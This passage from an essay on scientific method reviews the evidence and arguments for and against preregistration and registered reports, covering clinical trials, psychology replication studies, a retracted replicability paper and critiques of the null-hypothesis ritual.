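Medicine adopted registration first. A 1997 American law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website where researchers describe a trial and name its primary outcome, the result by which they will judge the treatment. Psychologists began doing the same in the 2010s. A full plan states the hypothesis, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone and the exact test, and a website records the date. A plan for the Beatles study would have had to state in advance that the researchers would adjust for fathers' ages, which seems unlikely.

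A journal can still reject a preregistered study because it found nothing. In 2013 the neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced a format that prevents this, called the registered report. More than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a 2025 guide. Researchers submit their question and methods before they collect data, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. They can add analyses they thought of later, as long as they label them.

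Preregistration makes the method explicit before and after the experiment. While running the experiment, the researcher can rely on habit as much as she likes, so thinking about the method hardly interferes with her work. Afterwards, anyone can compare the plan with the paper. But the researcher gives up some of the freedom to adjust the analysis that a physicist keeps under blind analysis.

### Heart trials, positive results and reviewers' ratings

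Comparisons of registered with unregistered research mostly favour registration, but none of them assigned researchers at random to register or not.

Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was preregistered, and all 25 later ones were. The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57%) and 2 of the later ones (8%).

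Kaplan and Irvin found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved something other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their outcome after seeing the results, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

But anything else that changed around 2000 could also have caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin say. They ruled out the possibility that later trials compared new drugs with effective ones instead of placebos, because about 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods. Later trials also had harder targets, but this doesn't explain the drop. By a rough count from their list, 16 of the earlier trials judged treatments by something like blood pressure or artery width, compared with 4 of the later ones. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000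 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

Better medical care is harder to rule out. Some early successes were real discoveries, such as beta-blockers after a heart attack and enalapril for heart failure, which doctors still prescribe. Later treatments had to improve on care that already included such drugs.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary psychology papers chosen at random. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is suspicious in itself, because even if every hypothesis tested were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only 80% of the results would be positive.

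So the ordinary literature must leave out many failures, unless psychologists run far larger studies than they usually do and their hypotheses are almost always right. The 44% is harder to interpret. Researchers choose when to use the format, and they may choose it for doubtful questions, such as whether someone else's surprising result will replicate. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a fixed plan from the effect of guaranteed publication.

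A study of ordinary preregistration, without the guarantee, suggests that the guarantee may matter more than preregistration itself. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. They expected fewer positive results in the preregistered group and didn't find them, although the preregistered studies tended to have larger samples. Another explanation is that many of the plans were too loose to constrain the researchers. In economics, Abel Brodeur and colleagues found signs of less selective analysis where researchers had registered a detailed plan, but not where they had only registered the study.

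Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to judge the quality of 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar subjects, as described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*. The ordinary papers did not score higher on any of 19 criteria. Reviewers rated the registered reports much more rigorous in method and analysis, and about as novel and creative as the ordinary papers.

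This doesn't show that the format made the papers better either. Careful researchers may be more likely to use it, and the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format, calls the study observational in its announcement, *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). Reviewers who regard a fixed plan as a sign of rigour would also rate such papers as more rigorous, whether or not their conclusions were more often true.

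### A retracted paper and other departures from the plan

For a while, reformers had what looked like more direct evidence. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported that four laboratories had made 16 new discoveries using large samples, preregistration and open methods, then tried to repeat one another's results. They succeeded 86% of the time, compared with about half in earlier projects of this kind. The paper's 17 authors included Leif Nelson, who worked on the Beatles study, and Jonathan Schooler, who worked on the study using the bank robbery film.

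Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer challenged the paper, and the journal retracted it in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months (Jessica Hullman, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*). The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), lists among the problems a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim". The authors had stated in the paper that these were preregistered. The project had begun with a different question, whether effects shrink as people repeat experiments. The authors agreed that the statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the journal's other concerns.

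The paper would have been weak evidence for preregistration even without this fault, because every laboratory followed the recommended practices, so there was nothing to compare the 86% with. The retraction shows that experts in preregistration can misdescribe their own plans and that a written record lets critics discover the error, though this can take a long time, as it did here after the journal's reviewers missed it.

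Smaller departures are common. *A manifesto for reproducible science* (Marcus Munafò and colleagues, 2017) cites a check of clinical trials in which only 13% reported exactly the outcomes they had registered. Most left out registered outcomes and added new ones. In a set of psychology experiments whose materials were public, about 40% of the papers omitted at least one experimental condition and about 70% omitted at least one measure. The omitted measures were much more likely than the reported ones to show no effect.

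Departing from a preregistered plan isn't always a fault. If a researcher plans to test 100 people and a snowstorm keeps seven at home, she should analyse the other 93 and explain why. But the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* argues that when a plan is meant to control the risk of false positives, any departure makes the calculated probability incorrect. The error would be tiny in the snowstorm case, but it could be large if she dropped seven people because their answers looked odd.

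Researchers leave some decisions out of the plan because they don't realise they are making them. Maziarz, in the 2026 conference paper *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a study by van Drimmelen and colleagues, who watched Dutch medical researchers conduct a registered trial. The researchers made some choices without considering any alternative, so they could not have registered them. This is tacit knowledge of the kind Polanyi described. Brian Nosek, a leading advocate of preregistration, and his co-authors concede part of the point in *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, which treats planning an analysis in advance as a skill that takes practice.

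### Weak theories

Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that reformers are addressing the wrong problem, because the underlying trouble is weak theory. A strong theory determines what researchers should compare. Astronomers used Newton's theory to work out where to look for Neptune, and they could hardly have claimed success by finding a planet somewhere else. A theory that "songs about age affect people's age" doesn't specify which song, which people or how to measure the effect. A researcher can fix these choices in advance, but she could have made many others, and she will learn little about the theory whichever she makes. Szollosi and colleagues also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead people to better theories.

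BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, accepts that a weak theory remains weak after a transparent test, but asks how strong a theory would have to be to settle every choice about outliers, missing data and statistical technique. Probably no theory is that strong. Millikan's hypothesis that electric charge comes in equal units was exact, but it didn't settle which oil drops to leave out.

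The objection is right that preregistration can't improve theories, but preregistration can still be useful. Researchers have the most freedom to find what they want where theories are weak, so a fixed plan should prevent the most false positives there. Whether planning also improves people's thinking is uncertain. In a survey of 288 researchers that Lakens (2025) presents, about 62% had preregistered a study at some time. Researchers named better planning and transparency as the main benefits and lack of time as the main obstacle. But their views of the benefits are impressions, like Medawar's about scientists who had studied method.

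### Whether the reformers' rules have a proof

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) complain in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* that reformers demand rigour from scientists while proposing rules that nobody has proved. Their main example is the rule that researchers may use data only once to test a hypothesis. Reformers have called this rule a "statistical law" and used it to argue for preregistration.

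Using the data twice does not always invalidate a test. Suppose a researcher compares two groups, sees that group A has the higher average, and only then decides to test whether A is really higher. If she uses the usual one-sided threshold, a standardised difference of 1.645, she will get a false positive 10% of the time, because she would have accepted an equally large difference in favour of B. If she raises the threshold to 1.96, the risk returns to 5% and her test is valid, even though she used the data twice. Devezer and colleagues prove more generally that a researcher can use the data beforehand as much as she likes, provided that her calculation accounts for how she used them.

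They also argue that preregistration can do harm. Many tests assume that the data follow a bell curve. If a researcher has registered such a test and the data turn out to contain many extreme values, following the plan exactly can make the risk of a false positive differ from the one she intended. If she departs from the plan, she needs the same correction she would have needed without one. She can also register a bad analysis, which will then have "a superficial veneer of rigor".

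The Dutch psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied to critics of his work in *The Torture of Straw Men*, a post on his group's blog, Bayesian Spectacles. He says the reformers' actual rule is only that nobody should test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. A researcher who searches her data for patterns doesn't know how many hypotheses she has considered and rejected by eye, so she can't calculate the correction for multiple testing. Preregistration is useful because people's memories are imperfect and they can't ignore what they now know.

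Each side seems to be right about different cases. The researcher with groups A and B can correct her test because she had exactly two options. Nobody could do this for the Beatles study, which had three songs, a dozen questions and an unplanned stopping point, and Simmons and colleagues had already rejected statistical correction for this reason. Devezer and colleagues prove that a test can be valid without preregistration, but they don't show that researchers who don't preregister usually make the right correction. They accept that registries are useful as a record of studies that might otherwise disappear.

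### The null ritual

The 5% threshold was itself an explicit method that was supposed to make research more rigorous. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in *Statistical Rituals* (2018), argues that it has become a ceremony. Gigerenzer (2016) sets out its steps:

1. Set up a "null" hypothesis that there is no difference, without saying what your own hypothesis predicts.
2. If the result is significant at 5%, reject the null and accept your own hypothesis.
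3. Always do this.

Gigerenzer calls this a ritual because people repeat it, fixate on particular numbers, fear punishment if they break the rules, and believe things about it that aren't true. The procedure removes judgment where statistical theory requires it, such as in choosing a threshold to suit the problem. Ronald Fisher, who did much to popularize the 5% level, later wrote that no scientist uses the same level in all circumstances.

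When a study finds p = 0.01, an identical study has only about a 73% chance of being significant at 5%, even if the true effect is exactly as large as the one observed. Gigerenzer reviewed surveys of psychologists and found that 20% of those who taught statistics, 39% of other academic staff and 66% of students believed that a result with p = 0.01 had a 99% chance of recurring. Anyone who believes this will see little reason to repeat an experiment.

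This is a problem for the argument from criticism, because statisticians have published criticisms of the null ritual for decades and researchers have kept performing it. A method that is easy to state is also easy to follow without thinking and easy for editors to require.

Preregistration could go the same way. A journal might award a badge for any registered plan, however vague, and readers might take the badge as proof of quality. Maziarz cites a study of 300 preregistered psychology papers, which found that the plans often lacked detail and researchers often departed from them without saying so. But a good plan requires researchers to state what their own hypothesis predicts, which the ritual does not. Registered reports offer more protection, because reviewers read the plan before the journal accepts it.

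### Room for exploration

Some scientists fear that preregistration will discourage discovery. Kepler tried other curves before the ellipse, and he could not have registered the ellipse before he thought of it. Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art* reports a dispute over preregistration at a 2018 psychology conference, where Richard Shiffrin, who builds mathematical models of memory, argued against it. Other speakers suggested that it would do little for people who build models by exploring data.

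Simmons and colleagues had answered a similar worry about their own rules. They wrote that researchers should explore, and then either say that they were exploring or repeat the successful analysis on new data. Kepler's ellipse passes this test, since anyone could check it against later positions of Mars. The rules of registered reports also allow unplanned analyses. Critics can reply that the label "exploratory" makes a result sound second-rate. Devezer and colleagues add that reformers who call exploratory statistics "wonky" may encourage people to do them badly, even though exploration also needs sound methods.

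Rubin and Donkin (2022) go further in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, arguing that a researcher who has publicly committed to a prediction has a reason to defend it, whereas someone who is exploring can accept whatever explanation fits best. This may be true of some people, but an explorer who wants to publish also has a reason to find something. The only evidence here is slight. Soderberg's reviewers did not find registered reports less novel or creative, but they saw only finished studies that somebody had thought suitable for the format, and nobody can rate the studies that researchers gave up or never thought of.

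### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent critics have moved from asking whether plans are necessary to asking whether they achieve their stated purpose. Daniël Lakens, a Dutch psychologist, defends preregistration because it lets other people judge how severe a test was. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false, an idea that owes a lot to Popper. Mark Rubin (2025), in a paper whose preprint is titled *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Popperian Severity* (2024), answers that this works only if researchers never depart from their plans. If they can depart from them whenever they see a good reason, the plan no longer fixes what they would have done with different data, and nobody can calculate how likely a false hypothesis was to pass.

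This is a good argument against taking the calculated probability literally. But readers are better off knowing which two things a researcher changed than not knowing whether anything changed.

Maziarz raises a different problem that would remain even if everyone followed a perfect plan. Journals favor results that differ from what they have already published, and small changes in design can change a result. Teams working on the same question therefore have a reason to register designs that are likely to contradict the others, a practice he calls "pre-hacking". The literature could fill up with honest, preregistered studies that disagree. Chance would add to the disagreement. If 20 teams register different tests of an effect that doesn't exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to find it. Without a registry, readers might never learn that there had been 20 attempts, and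 even with one, they would have to look.

People also disagree about what kind of evidence would settle the matter. Hilda Bastian, writing on a PLOS blog about a Royal Society workshop, found little evidence on the effects of preregistration outside fields where it is well established, such as clinical trials. Lakens has written that he doesn't expect evidence to convince him that reform is improving science, and that this is not a problem because the case for a fair test rests on principle. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, objects that such reforms are not as value-free as Lakens claims. We can conclude from Lakens's principle that a registered plan makes it possible to check a researcher, but not how often anyone checks or whether the possibility of being checked makes researchers reason better.

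*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 55% held up by the usual test, although 13 ways of measuring success gave figures from 29% to 75%. Most of those papers date from before preregistration became common in these fields, so a similar project on papers from the 2020s could show whether the rate has risen. That comparison would share the weakness of Kaplan and Irvin's, since much else has changed too.

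A randomised trial wouldn't have that weakness. In their 2022 *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, Nosek and colleagues asked the US National Science Foundation to fund one on registered reports. It would be close to the controlled study that Shalizi wanted to know about in 1997.
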